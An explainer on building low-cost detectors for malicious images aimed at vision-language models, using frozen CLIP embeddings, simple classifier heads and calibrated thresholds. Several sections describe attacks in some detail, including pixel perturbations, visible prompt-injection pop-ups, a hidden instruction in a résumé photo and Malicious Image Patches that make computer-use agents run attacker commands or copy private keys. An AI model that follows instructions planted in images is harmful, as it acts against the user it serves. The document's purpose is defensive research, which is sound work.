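# Detecting malicious images with CLIP embeddings and a simple classifier

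## What is a malicious image, and what does CLIP make of it?

A malicious image is one that somebody makes or spreads to do harm, either by misleading an AI model or through what the picture shows. Many AI systems now take images as well as text. A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder attached. The encoder turns a picture into numbers, and the language model uses those numbers and the user's words to write its answer. Chatbots use such models to describe photographs and read documents. Computer-using agents use them to operate a machine. The agent takes a screenshot, the model writes the next click or command, and ordinary software carries it out.

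One way to look for malicious images with little compute is to reuse an existing image encoder, such as CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image into a short vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. A small classifier called the head, which can be as simple as a logistic regression, then labels the embedding benign or malicious. Only the head needs training, while the encoder stays frozen, meaning its weights do not change. The encoder and head together are called an embedding detector, and the model it protects is called the target model.

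### Three kinds of malicious image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, found by optimisation, that makes a model err or obey the attacker. Researchers usually put a cap on the change. If $x$ is the original image and $z$ the altered one, the cap is

$$\|z - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no colour value of any pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice is 4/255: each pixel stores its red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255, and none of them may move by more than four steps. People rarely notice. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, show what such a change can do to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Given a street photograph, LLaVA produced a caption about a busy city street. Given the perturbed copy, which looks the same, it produced an invitation to visit a web link of the attacker's choosing.

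Visible instructions require no such optimisation of pixels, because the attacker just puts words in the picture. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term visual prompt injection for malicious content, such as a pop-up, that an attacker places on a web page to draw an agent away from its user's task. The words can look harmless. One of the paper's test pop-ups reads like an ordinary notice that the session has expired, with a sign-in button, and the attacker's address is in the page's code, where it doesn't appear in a screenshot. Borderline cases include text too faint for people to see and text that becomes legible only after software shrinks the image.

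Other images, such as hateful memes, have content that directly harms the people who see it, with no model involved. Finding them is a job for content moderation, and CLIP is reasonably good at it. *CLIP*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, reports that it is competitive at detecting hateful memes. But a moderation filter works from what a picture shows, and a perturbed photograph of a street still looks like an ordinary street. Most of what follows concerns perturbations and visible instructions.

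Detection rates can differ widely between these kinds of image. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark of detectors for web agents, GPT-4o prompted to act as a detector flagged 75% of the screenshots that contained malicious pop-ups, but only between 12% and 29% of the images in each of three sets with imperceptible perturbations. A single accuracy figure for "malicious images" therefore depends heavily on which kinds the testers collected.

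Attacks also differ in who the attacker is. A jailbreak image is made to get a model to produce output it was trained to refuse, and the attacker is normally the person who uploads it. An image prompt injection carries instructions for the model, as visible text or as a perturbation, and typically comes from a third party, with the user as the victim. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé photo. When a hiring manager asks for a neutral summary, the model returns a strong recommendation to interview. The manager would welcome a filter, but a user with a jailbreak image would want to get around it and can keep trying.

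### Malicious Image Patches

A perturbed image can hijack an agent that operates a Windows computer. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) perturbed one region of the screen, called a Malicious Image Patch, which covered about one-seventh of the screenshot. The patch was either part of the desktop wallpaper or a picture in a social media post, and it looked harmless to a person in both settings. When the agent captured the patch in a routine screenshot, its model wrote the attacker's commands instead of the next step of the user's task. The agent's software runs whatever commands the model writes. One patch made the agent flood the computer's memory with junk, and another made it open a pornographic website.

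A patch is a practical threat only if it works in situations the attacker did not foresee. To test this, Aichberger and colleagues fitted their patches to 12 user requests and 12 screen layouts, then tried them on 12 other requests and 12 other layouts. They counted a success only when the model's output matched the attacker's commands exactly. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, the patches succeeded in every trial on the new requests and layouts. At a temperature of 1, which makes the output more random, they succeeded in 75% to 90% of trials, depending on the setting and the command. Patches fitted to only one request and one layout worked on some new requests but on no new layouts.

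The patches also worked when the agent used an unfamiliar screen parser, the component that locates buttons and text before the model gets the screenshot. They succeeded in 40% to 98% of these trials at temperature 0.

The patches did not work on models they had not been fitted to. One patch, fitted jointly to three versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.2 Vision, worked on those three at least nine times in ten. It failed on a fourth version from the same family that was not used in the fitting. An attacker must therefore know or guess which model the victim runs. Aichberger and colleagues answer that if agents became as popular as chatbots, one success in a million would still compromise hundreds of systems. The arithmetic is right, but their experiments put the patch on the screen and did not measure how often an agent would come across one.

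A second reason to read the high success rates with care is that they count commands written, and a written command can still fail. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed patches on live web pages they controlled and tracked whether each attack changed the computer. Across 600 cases on five open models, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the agent's software accepted the result as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer changed as the attacker wanted in 20.3%. Malformed commands and clicks in the wrong place caused much of the drop. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's text every time without a single harmful result, while the attack fully succeeded in 55.8% of cases on Qwen3.5-4B. In a separate check of position, a patch succeeded in 11 of 12 trials where it had been fitted to appear, and in none of 96 when it was moved elsewhere on the page.

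So the danger is real, but the attacks are brittle. Twenty per cent is still far too high for a machine that holds private keys, which were among the files the hijacked agents copied.

### What the attacker knows

The failure on an unfamiliar model is due to the attacker's limited access to it. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, such as the 11 billion downloadable weights of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, and can compute how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its answers, for example by submitting ten test pages to an agent and reading the ten replies.

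An attacker without access to a closed model's weights can perturb an image against an open model and hope that the effect carries over. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to get commercial models to describe a perturbed photograph as if it showed something else. But *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tried existing transferred perturbation attacks on a harder goal, making a model reveal personal data or issue an exact command to a software tool, and recorded a 0% success rate.

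The difference in goals probably explains most of this, since many different sentences would count as a wrong description, but a command has to be exact. Chen and colleagues point out that a model with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens has $N^L$ possible outputs of length $L$. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a command 33 tokens long, that is $10^{165}$ possible outputs, and the attacker wants only one of them.

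Visible text does much better on the same task, so it is currently the better choice for an attacker who wants a closed commercial model to take a precise action. Chen and colleagues' attack places a line of text on the image. It got commercial models, including GPT-5.5, to produce malicious tool commands at least 47% of the time, and open-weight models at least 82% of the time.

Keeping an agent's weights private protects it less than it might seem, though, because many companies build agents by fine-tuning an open model. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) perturbed the picture of one of five products in a mock web shop. Shopping agents picked that product 83.7% of the time on average, compared with 20% when the picture was clean. Seip and Hein needed white-box access to a model to make the perturbed picture, but the picture also worked on fine-tuned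 versions of that model without access to their weights.

An attacker may know about the detector as well as the target model, and can then aim at both.

### How CLIP turns an image into a vector

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained two neural networks together on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. One network turns images into vectors, and the other turns text into vectors of the same length.

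ViT-B/32, one of the smaller versions of the image encoder, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 32 by 32. This gives 7 × 7 = 49 squares, called patches, and each becomes a vector. A transformer, the same type of network that underlies language models, then updates each vector layer by layer using information from the others. One extra vector, tied to no patch, gathers information from all of them. After the last layer, a linear step turns this extra vector into the pooled vector, which represents the whole picture with 512 numbers. The input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, so the encoder outputs roughly one number for every 300 in the input.

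To compare two vectors $u$ and $v$, CLIP normalises them, dividing each by its own length, and then multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors' lengths don't affect it, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

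Training pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Take a batch of $N$ image–text pairs, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. The quantity that training makes small is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right],$$

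where $\tau$ is a scaling number that CLIP learns along with its weights. The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of the whole batch; the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. If every similarity were equal, the loss would be $\log 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect matcher would bring it close to zero.

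This objective rewards the use of anything in a picture that helps to tell its caption from 32,767 others. Words in the picture often help, and CLIP learned to read them to some extent. When OpenAI's researchers rendered film-review sentences as images, a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors judged their sentiment as accurately as a simple word-based model given the text itself. CLIP's reading is unreliable, and it identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly without further training, but its vectors can still give a detector some information about visible instructions in an image.

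Perturbations can change CLIP's output, even though captions do not mention faint pixel noise and so nothing in the objective directly rewards recording it. In the example by Schlarmann and colleagues, a perturbation changed LLaVA's caption from a street to a web link. LLaVA's language model receives the image only through a frozen CLIP encoder, so the perturbation must have changed that encoder's output. The pooled vectors of the clean and perturbed streets might still be nearly the same, because Radford and colleagues found that similarity in CLIP's vector space depends so heavily on meaning that pictures of different footballs could get almost identical vectors. LLaVA uses a larger CLIP than ViT-B/32, so the example does not show how much the 512 pooled numbers change.

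### Measuring a detector

The head of an embedding detector gives each image a score, and the detector flags images that score above a threshold set by its operator. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious images that the detector flags. If it flags 180 of 200 malicious images, its TPR is 0.90. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign images that it flags. If it flags 100 of 10,000 benign images, its FPR is 0.01. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but never reduce them, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

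AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random malicious image scores higher than a random benign one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two malicious images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The malicious image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but less so for deciding whether to run one. At an FPR of 0.01, an agent that takes 500 screenshots a day would get five false alarms daily. If its operator sets the threshold strictly enough to avoid them, even a detector with a high AUROC may miss many attacks.

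## How is the detector built and run?

Building an embedding detector requires a set of labelled images, one run of the encoder on each, and a short optimisation to fit the head. *WAInjectBench* includes a simple version, trained on 1,000 benign photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes, and 1,000 malicious images from JailGuard, an earlier detection project. CLIP ViT-B/32 turns each image into a vector, and the head is a logistic regression with a threshold of 0.93. This detector missed nearly all the web attacks in the benchmark, but it has all the standard parts, and other researchers have varied each of them.

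### Collecting and encoding the images

The benign training images should resemble the malicious ones in everything except the attack. Otherwise the classifier can separate them by subject, size or compression, and it will look accurate until it is run on a different kind of benign image. In the *WAInjectBench* detector, the two classes came from different collections, so the classifier could have relied on differences between the collections.

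Pairing the images reduces this risk. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, for the related task of telling photographs from AI-generated pictures. They gave the caption of each real photograph to an image generator, so that every photograph had a generated partner with the same subject. They also found that a poor benign set made detection worse. When they took their photographs from LSUN instead of COCO, average AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.790. LSUN covers only a few categories, its pictures are all the same size, and most have the same compression setting.

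Every perturbation attack starts from a clean image, so each perturbed image already has a clean one to pair with. In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) trained a detector on 8,000 such pairs, each a photograph and its perturbed copy, to protect a CLIP classifier. They kept both images of a pair in the same split of the data, because testing the detector on near-copies of its training images would overstate its performance. In testing, they counted only successful attacks, where the classifier was right about the clean image and wrong about the perturbed one.

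The training set can be small. When Wan and Yang increased theirs from 256 pairs to 8,000, the average number of missed attacks fell from 10.3 to 1.0 out of 3,066, and most of the improvement came before 4,000 pairs. Cozzolino and colleagues got good results on generated images with ten training images of each class, but they needed about 100 of each when the test images had been resized and compressed.

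Next, software resizes every image to the encoder's input size, 224 by 224 pixels for ViT-B/32, which discards much of the detail in a large screenshot. The encoder then turns each image into a vector. Because the encoder is frozen, the same image always gives the same vector, so developers can store the vectors and try many heads without running the encoder again. At four bytes per number, 2,000 vectors of 512 numbers take up about 4 megabytes. A head works only with the encoder and resizing method that produced its training vectors. The same coordinate means something else in another version of CLIP, so a developer who changes the encoder has to encode every image again and retrain the head.

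Normalisation puts the vectors on a common scale. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, divide each embedding by its length, as CLIP does when it compares an image with a text. Wan and Yang instead standardise each coordinate by subtracting its average over benign training images and dividing by its standard deviation, so that no coordinate dominates merely because its values are large. Dividing by the length could remove evidence of an attack. CLIP's image vectors get longer as an image gets noisier, according to earlier work cited by Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*.

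### Fitting the head

Logistic regression gives each coordinate of the embedding $z$ a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and a constant, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot z + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant, and $w \cdot z + b$ is the logit. For an embedding of 512 numbers, the head has 512 weights and one constant, for a total of 513 parameters.

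Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that make the following loss as small as possible over $N$ training images, where $y_i$ is 1 if image $i$ is malicious and 0 if it is benign:

$$\mathcal{L}(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i)\Big] + \lambda \|w\|^2.$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the head gives a malicious image a low $p$ or a benign image a high $p$. The second is the regularisation term, which penalises large weights, with a strength $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) describes a head of the same form for detecting AI-generated images, using weight decay, which is closely related to this penalty.

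The slope of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)\,z_i + 2\lambda w.$$

An optimiser moves $w$ against this slope, which shifts $w$ towards the embeddings of malicious images and away from those of benign ones. The images whose scores are most wrong have the most influence. The loss is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

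The penalty matters because a linear head with 512 inputs can easily overfit a small training set. A flat boundary in 512 dimensions can split almost any 513 points into any two groups, even if the labels are random, so perfect accuracy on 500 training images is no evidence that the head has learned a real pattern. If the training set is separable, the cross-entropy also keeps falling as the weights grow, and without a penalty the scores drift towards 0 and 1.

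A toy head with three coordinates shows the arithmetic. Let $w = (4, -2, 1)$ and $b = -0.5$. For the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), the logit is

$$4 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0 - 0.5 = 0.3,$$

which gives $p = 0.57$. For (0.8, 0.6, 0) the logit is 1.5 and $p = 0.82$. If both images are malicious, they add 0.55 and 0.20 to the sum in the cross-entropy. If both are benign, they add 0.85 and 1.70, so the confident mistake costs twice as much as the hesitant one.

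The threshold determines which of these two images the detector flags. At 0.5 it flags both, at 0.8 only the second, and at 0.93 (a logit of 2.59) neither. If both images are malicious, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.93 lowers the TPR on them from 100% to zero, with no change to the encoder or the weights.

### Choosing the threshold

A threshold such as 0.93 doesn't mean the same thing for every detector. When embeddings have length 1, the logit can't exceed $\|w\| + b$. In the toy head, $\|w\|$ is about 4.58, so the highest possible $p$ is 0.98. If a stronger penalty halved the weights and left $b$ unchanged, the highest possible $p$ would drop to 0.86, and a detector with a threshold of 0.93 would never flag anything.

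An image with a $p$ of 0.93 can be far less than 93% likely to be malicious, because half of the training images in *WAInjectBench* were malicious and the share in ordinary use is far lower. If the head is perfectly calibrated on a half-and-half mixture, 0.93 means odds of about 13 to 1 in that mixture. If only one image in 1,000 is malicious, the same score means a probability of about 1.3%.

Developers set the threshold on held-out images that were not used to train the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far put 70% of their images in the training set, 15% in a validation set for choosing the threshold, and 15% in the test set. Leaving the threshold at 0.5 works less well. Cozzolino and colleagues did this to imitate a user without calibration data, and their accuracy on some generators fell as the training set grew, even though AUROC rose, because the best threshold had moved away from 0.5.

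An operator who mainly wants to limit false alarms can set the threshold from benign images alone. The simple way is to score many of them and pick the value that the desired fraction exceeds. But a lucky sample with few high-scoring images would make the threshold too low, and the detector would then raise more false alarms than planned. Wan and Yang guard against this with what statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson rule. They sort $n$ benign scores from lowest to highest and use the $k$-th as the threshold, where $k$ is the smallest rank for which

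$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}(1-\alpha)^i\alpha^{\,n-i} \le \delta.$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the highest FPR the operator will accept, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true FPR is above $\alpha$ because the sample was unrepresentative. Wan and Yang used 50,000 benign images with $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The Neyman–Pearson rule leaves 38 of those images above the threshold, compared with 50 under the simple method, which gives a small safety margin.

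The rule also gives a minimum sample size. The most cautious threshold is the highest benign score, but even that is too low if every image in the sample scores below the true cut-off, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. Keeping this probability below 5% takes at least 2,995 benign images for an FPR of 0.1%, or 299 for an FPR of 1%. A developer with only 200 benign screenshots therefore can't support a claimed FPR of 0.1%, whichever classifier head they use.

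More calibration images also make the FPR steadier. Wan and Yang observed FPRs from 0.007% to 0.036% across repeated random draws of 3,000 images, and from 0.024% to 0.031% with 20,000 images. These rates are well under the 0.1% limit partly because their detector raises an alarm only if a second classifier agrees.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration images are independent draws from the same source as the images the detector will process. For example, it does not cover screenshots if the threshold was set on holiday photographs.

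### Other types of head

A linear support vector machine (SVM) also draws a flat boundary, but places it to leave the widest gap between the two classes. Cozzolino and colleagues chose one after trying several simple classifiers. Wan and Yang use one as their second classifier, to check images flagged by three other heads.

A small neural network can learn a curved boundary. One of Wan and Yang's heads has 2,304 inputs, a hidden layer of 64 units and one output score, with 147,585 parameters in total. A linear head on the same inputs has 2,305 parameters. Used alone with the SVM check, each head caught 99.92% of attacks. The network raised about 26 false alarms per 100,000 benign images, compared with about 31 for the linear head. Their training losses differed slightly, so the comparison isn't exact, but the extra parameters seem to have helped very little.

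A neural network makes more sense when the inputs are measurements of different kinds. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare each image with 70 general text prompts in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. They reduce the similarities to 43 numbers. Some describe how evenly the image matches the categories, and others describe how much the similarities change after a slight shift or blur. A network with three hidden layers and about 52,000 parameters turns those numbers into a score.

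Distance-based heads do without a boundary between two classes. They measure how far an embedding lies from those of benign images, on the assumption that an attack pushes it into unusual territory. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, tested several. Their nearest-neighbour score is the average distance to the $k$ closest embeddings in a batch of clean images, and for CLIP they used the 10 closest out of a batch of 128. Their Mahalanobis score is

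$$s(z) = \sqrt{(z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average clean embedding and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much clean embeddings vary in each direction. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, independently. A shift of 0.05 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and as 5 in the second. The score can thus pick up a small movement in a direction where benign images hardly vary.

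Estimating the covariance matrix takes many images, however. For 512 coordinates it has 131,328 distinct entries, and with fewer than 513 images it cannot be inverted unless the developer blends it with a simpler matrix. The nearest-neighbour score does not require that many images.

Text prompts can also serve as a head, because CLIP places images and texts in the same space. Krakover and colleagues wrote ten descriptions of damaged images, such as "An image with corrupted pixels", and computed each one's cosine similarity to the input image. They standardised the ten similarities using 200 clean images and combined them in a weighted sum. The weights came from principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most among the clean images.

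The heads differ most in the data they require:

| Head | Benign images | Malicious images |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression or linear SVM | Yes; 1,000 in *WAInjectBench* | Yes; 1,000 in the same detector |
| Small neural network | Yes; 8,000 and a further pool for Wan and Yang | Yes; 8,000 perturbed copies |
| Nearest neighbours | Yes, as reference points; batches of 128 for Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | Not for the score |
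| Mahalanobis distance | Yes; at least 513 for 512 coordinates, or fewer with a blended matrix | Not for the score |
| Similarity to text prompts | Yes; 200 for Krakover and colleagues | Not for the score, but for choosing the prompts |

The score doesn't require attacked images, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set their thresholds on a mixture of clean and attacked images. That is easy to avoid, since the Neyman–Pearson rule works with any score and needs only benign images.

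Krakover and colleagues call their method zero-shot, meaning that it needs no training examples of attacks, but they picked the prompts by hand according to how well they worked on a validation set, which weakens that claim. The wording mattered a great deal, and the prompt "A noisy image" was useless against every attack they tried. Principal component analysis also does not determine the sign of the weights, so a developer needs either some attacked images or an assumption to decide whether a high score or a low one is suspicious.

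### Which encoder, which layer, which vector

Encoders with the same architecture can perform quite differently depending on how many images they were trained on. Cozzolino and colleagues compared versions of a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, trained on between 0.4 billion and 12.8 billion images. Detection of generated images improved by about ten percentage points from the smallest training set to the largest.

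The developer must also choose which of the encoder's layers to take the vector from. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the standard way to compare layers, which is to fit a linear classifier to the output of each one. In its experiments, the classes became easier to separate with each successive layer. But that network had been trained to recognise those classes, whereas CLIP was not trained to separate malicious images from benign ones, so its last layer may not be the best choice for the detector.

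The last layer works well for identifying visible text. In *Dyslexify* (2025), researchers overlaid the name of a wrong category at a random place on each photograph. A linear classifier on the last layer identified the overlaid name more than 99% of the time in every CLIP model they tested. But a detector must also distinguish an attacker's words from the ordinary text on most web pages.

Detecting fine pixel changes may call for vectors from an earlier layer of CLIP. *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) argues that the last layer suppresses small visual differences that do not alter the meaning, so it uses vectors from an intermediate layer. *Unraveling Hidden Representations* (2025) reports plots in which real and generated images overlapped in CLIP's first and last layers but were easy to separate in the middle ones. Both papers study generated images, which can differ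 from photographs in many ways that a perturbed photograph does not.

Wan and Yang provide more direct evidence. ViT-B/32 has 12 layers, and they joined the 768-number outputs of layers 4, 8 and 12 into the 2,304-number vector. A head that used only layer 12 caught 98.71% of attacks and missed about 40, while the heads that used all three layers caught 99.92% and each missed two or three. The layer-12 head also raised fewer false alarms, 8 per 100,000 instead of about 30, so part of the gap may come from a stricter operating point. Earlier layers evidently help, but the last layer alone is enough to detect most attacks.

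CLIP's final linear step reduces the 768 numbers from layer 12 to the 512 of the pooled vector. The longer vector is the safer choice for a linear head because any weighting of the 512 numbers is equivalent to some weighting of the 768, but not vice versa. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* uses the vector from before the linear step.

ViT-B/32 also produces a vector for each of its 49 image squares. A pop-up or a Malicious Image Patch that covers a seventh of the screen takes up about seven squares, and the pooled vector mixes their content with the rest of the image, which can weaken the signal of the attack. A detector could instead score each square separately and flag the image if any score is high. This would also show roughly where the attack is, but it would cause more false alarms. If each square had an FPR of 0.1% and the errors were independent, the whole image would have an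 FPR of 4.8%. Neighbouring squares are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but the threshold would still have to be stricter than for a single vector. Wan and Yang, and Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, both use the pooled vector.

### Running cost

The detector resizes, encodes and normalises each new image in the same way as the training images, and the head then scores it. The encoder takes almost all of the time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several detectors on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, one image at a time. An encoder pass plus a nearest-neighbour or Mahalanobis score took between 6.0 and 6.2 milliseconds. A baseline that used only CLIP's classification confidence took 5.9, so the distance calculation added less than 0.4 milliseconds. A logistic regression needs only 512 multiplications and should add even less.

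More elaborate heads take longer to run. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector took 12.8 milliseconds when it used only the original image, and about 30 milliseconds when it also encoded three slightly altered copies. Krakover and colleagues' ten-prompt method took 9.1 milliseconds per image in batches of 64 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

These times exclude loading the images, and a machine without a graphics processor would be slower. At these speeds, checking an agent's 500 daily screenshots would take about three seconds of A100 time, and checking a platform's ten million daily uploads would take about 17 hours. The detector adds less time if the system already runs the same CLIP encoder for another purpose. Wan and Yang's detector reuses the encoder pass of the classifier it protects, and its heads add a total of 2.62 milliseconds per image.

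## Why does an encoder trained on captions react to changes people cannot see?

CLIP's training objective rewards embeddings that match captions but has no term that penalises the encoder for recording other information. A perturbation too faint to see can therefore still move the embedding. How far it moves depends mainly on the size of the perturbation and on whether the attacker aimed it at CLIP or at another model.

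For a small perturbation $\delta$, an encoder $f$ is roughly linear:

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta.$$

The matrix $J$ records how much each of the 512 output numbers changes with each of the 150,528 input numbers. In this approximation, at most 512 independent directions of change in the input can affect the embedding. Random noise spreads over all 150,528 directions, so on average only 512/150,528 of its squared length, or 0.34%, falls in those 512 directions. An attacker with CLIP's weights can concentrate the perturbation there and move the embedding much further than random noise of the same size would.

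This explains why CLIP reacts to attacks on CLIP itself. If the attacker targeted a different model, CLIP reacts only if it happens to be sensitive to the same changes.

CLIP's training can reward some sensitivity to low-level detail. A few captions mention image quality, with words like "grainy" or "blurry". Traces of how a picture was made can also help predict its caption. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) studies such traces in vision encoders, mainly the faint artefacts of JPEG compression, and explains that training keeps any feature that reduces the error, relevant or not. As a visible example, pictures of cardboard boxes in LAION, a public collection of captioned images, often carry watermarks. If product photographs and holiday snaps tend to come from different cameras, camera artefacts also help CLIP pick the right caption.

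### A shift in a common direction

The best evidence that CLIP reacts to attacks on other models comes from A4D, the ten-prompt detector that Krakover and colleagues presented at ECCV 2026. They perturbed images to attack four ordinary image classifiers, then ran those images through CLIP. Even small perturbations lowered the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean image and its perturbed copy.

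The embeddings also moved in a common direction. As the perturbations grew, the average perturbed embedding moved steadily away from the average clean one. If each embedding had moved in a random direction, the movements would mostly have cancelled out and the two averages would have stayed close.

Krakover and colleagues tested seven attacks:

- FGSM takes a single step, moving each colour value up or down by the full allowance, whichever raises the classifier's error.
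- BIM takes many smaller steps of the same kind.
- PGD works like BIM but starts from a random point.
- AutoAttack runs a battery of four attacks.
- Square is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's scores.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer.
- CW, named after Carlini and Wagner, trades off the size of the change against how wrong the answer becomes.

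The first five could move a colour value by up to 8/255. DeepFool and CW had no fixed allowance.

Their simplest detector scores an image by how close its embedding is to the point that perturbed embeddings move towards. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the detector's AUROC was 0.939 for FGSM and 0.892 for PGD, but only about 0.66 for CW and DeepFool. The method relies on every attack causing much the same shift.

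A4D relaxes that assumption by using ten text prompts instead of one endpoint. Besides general descriptions of damage, they include "An image with high-frequency noise" and "An image that contains tampering". The score is

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{10} v_j\,\frac{u_j - m_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $u_j$ is the image's similarity to prompt $j$, $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are that similarity's average and standard deviation over clean images, and $v_j$ is the prompt's weight from the principal component analysis. Suppose clean images have an average similarity of 0.20 to one prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.01. An image with a similarity of 0.23 is three standard deviations above average, and if the prompt's weight is 0.4, it adds 1.2 to the score.

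The direction in which clean images vary most also reveals an attack. A plausible reason is that ordinary photographs already differ in grain and texture, and a perturbation pushes an image further along the same scale.

The table gives AUROCs on Tiny-ImageNet. The last row is for a wavelet noise estimate, a classical measure of graininess that uses no neural network.

| Detector and classifier attacked | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Square | CW | DeepFool |
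|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to endpoint | 0.939 | 0.892 | 0.878 | 0.824 | 0.854 | 0.663 | 0.668 |
| A4D, Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.936 | 0.780 | 0.776 |
| A4D, ResNet34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| A4D, DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 |
| A4D, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.982 | 0.628 | 0.635 |
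| Wavelet noise estimate, Wide ResNet | 0.996 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.829 | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.501 |

The noise estimate in the wavelet row ties with A4D on FGSM, so measuring noise is enough to detect that attack. CLIP adds the most on Square, where A4D scores 0.936 and the wavelet estimate scores 0.703, and on CW and DeepFool, where the wavelet estimate is no better than guessing.

The principal component contributes little. For DeiT-Small, a simpler rule based on the highest of the ten similarities gave an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.925 for A4D. Krakover and colleagues say they made this comparison on validation images, but A4D's figures are identical to its main results for DeiT-Small. They apparently chose the scoring rule using the test images, which slightly inflates the results.

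### Why CW and DeepFool leave a weaker trace

One reason some attacks are harder to detect is that their perturbations are smaller. In the linear approximation, halving the perturbation halves the shift in the embedding, while the ordinary differences between photographs stay the same. DeepFool stops soon after the attacked classifier's prediction changes, and CW penalizes larger perturbations. FGSM uses the largest perturbation it is allowed, even when a smaller one would change the prediction.

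Krakover and colleagues emphasise shape instead. FGSM and similar attacks add what looks like random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to, while CW and DeepFool mostly change pixels along the edges of objects. To check this, they ran an edge detector on 200 images and on the perturbations each attack made to them. The edges in the image and the perturbation matched more closely for CW and DeepFool than for the other five attacks.

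Both explanations fit the results, because the attacks with edge-like perturbations are also the ones designed to keep the change small. Scaling a CW perturbation up to the size of an FGSM one would help tell them apart. If the AUROC then rose to match FGSM's, size would be the main cause.

The low figures for CW and DeepFool may understate how detectable attacks on agents are. A very small perturbation can change a classifier's answer, but making a model write an exact command is much harder and probably takes a larger perturbation, which should leave a stronger trace.

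### How far attacked embeddings lie from clean ones

A detector can also measure how unusual an embedding is without assuming that it shifted in a particular direction. GAD-VLP, a 2025 method, does this with four measures. Vashagh and Razavi-Far list them as nearest-neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality. GeoDetect, from the research group behind GAD-VLP, uses the same measures and adds a theory of why they work.

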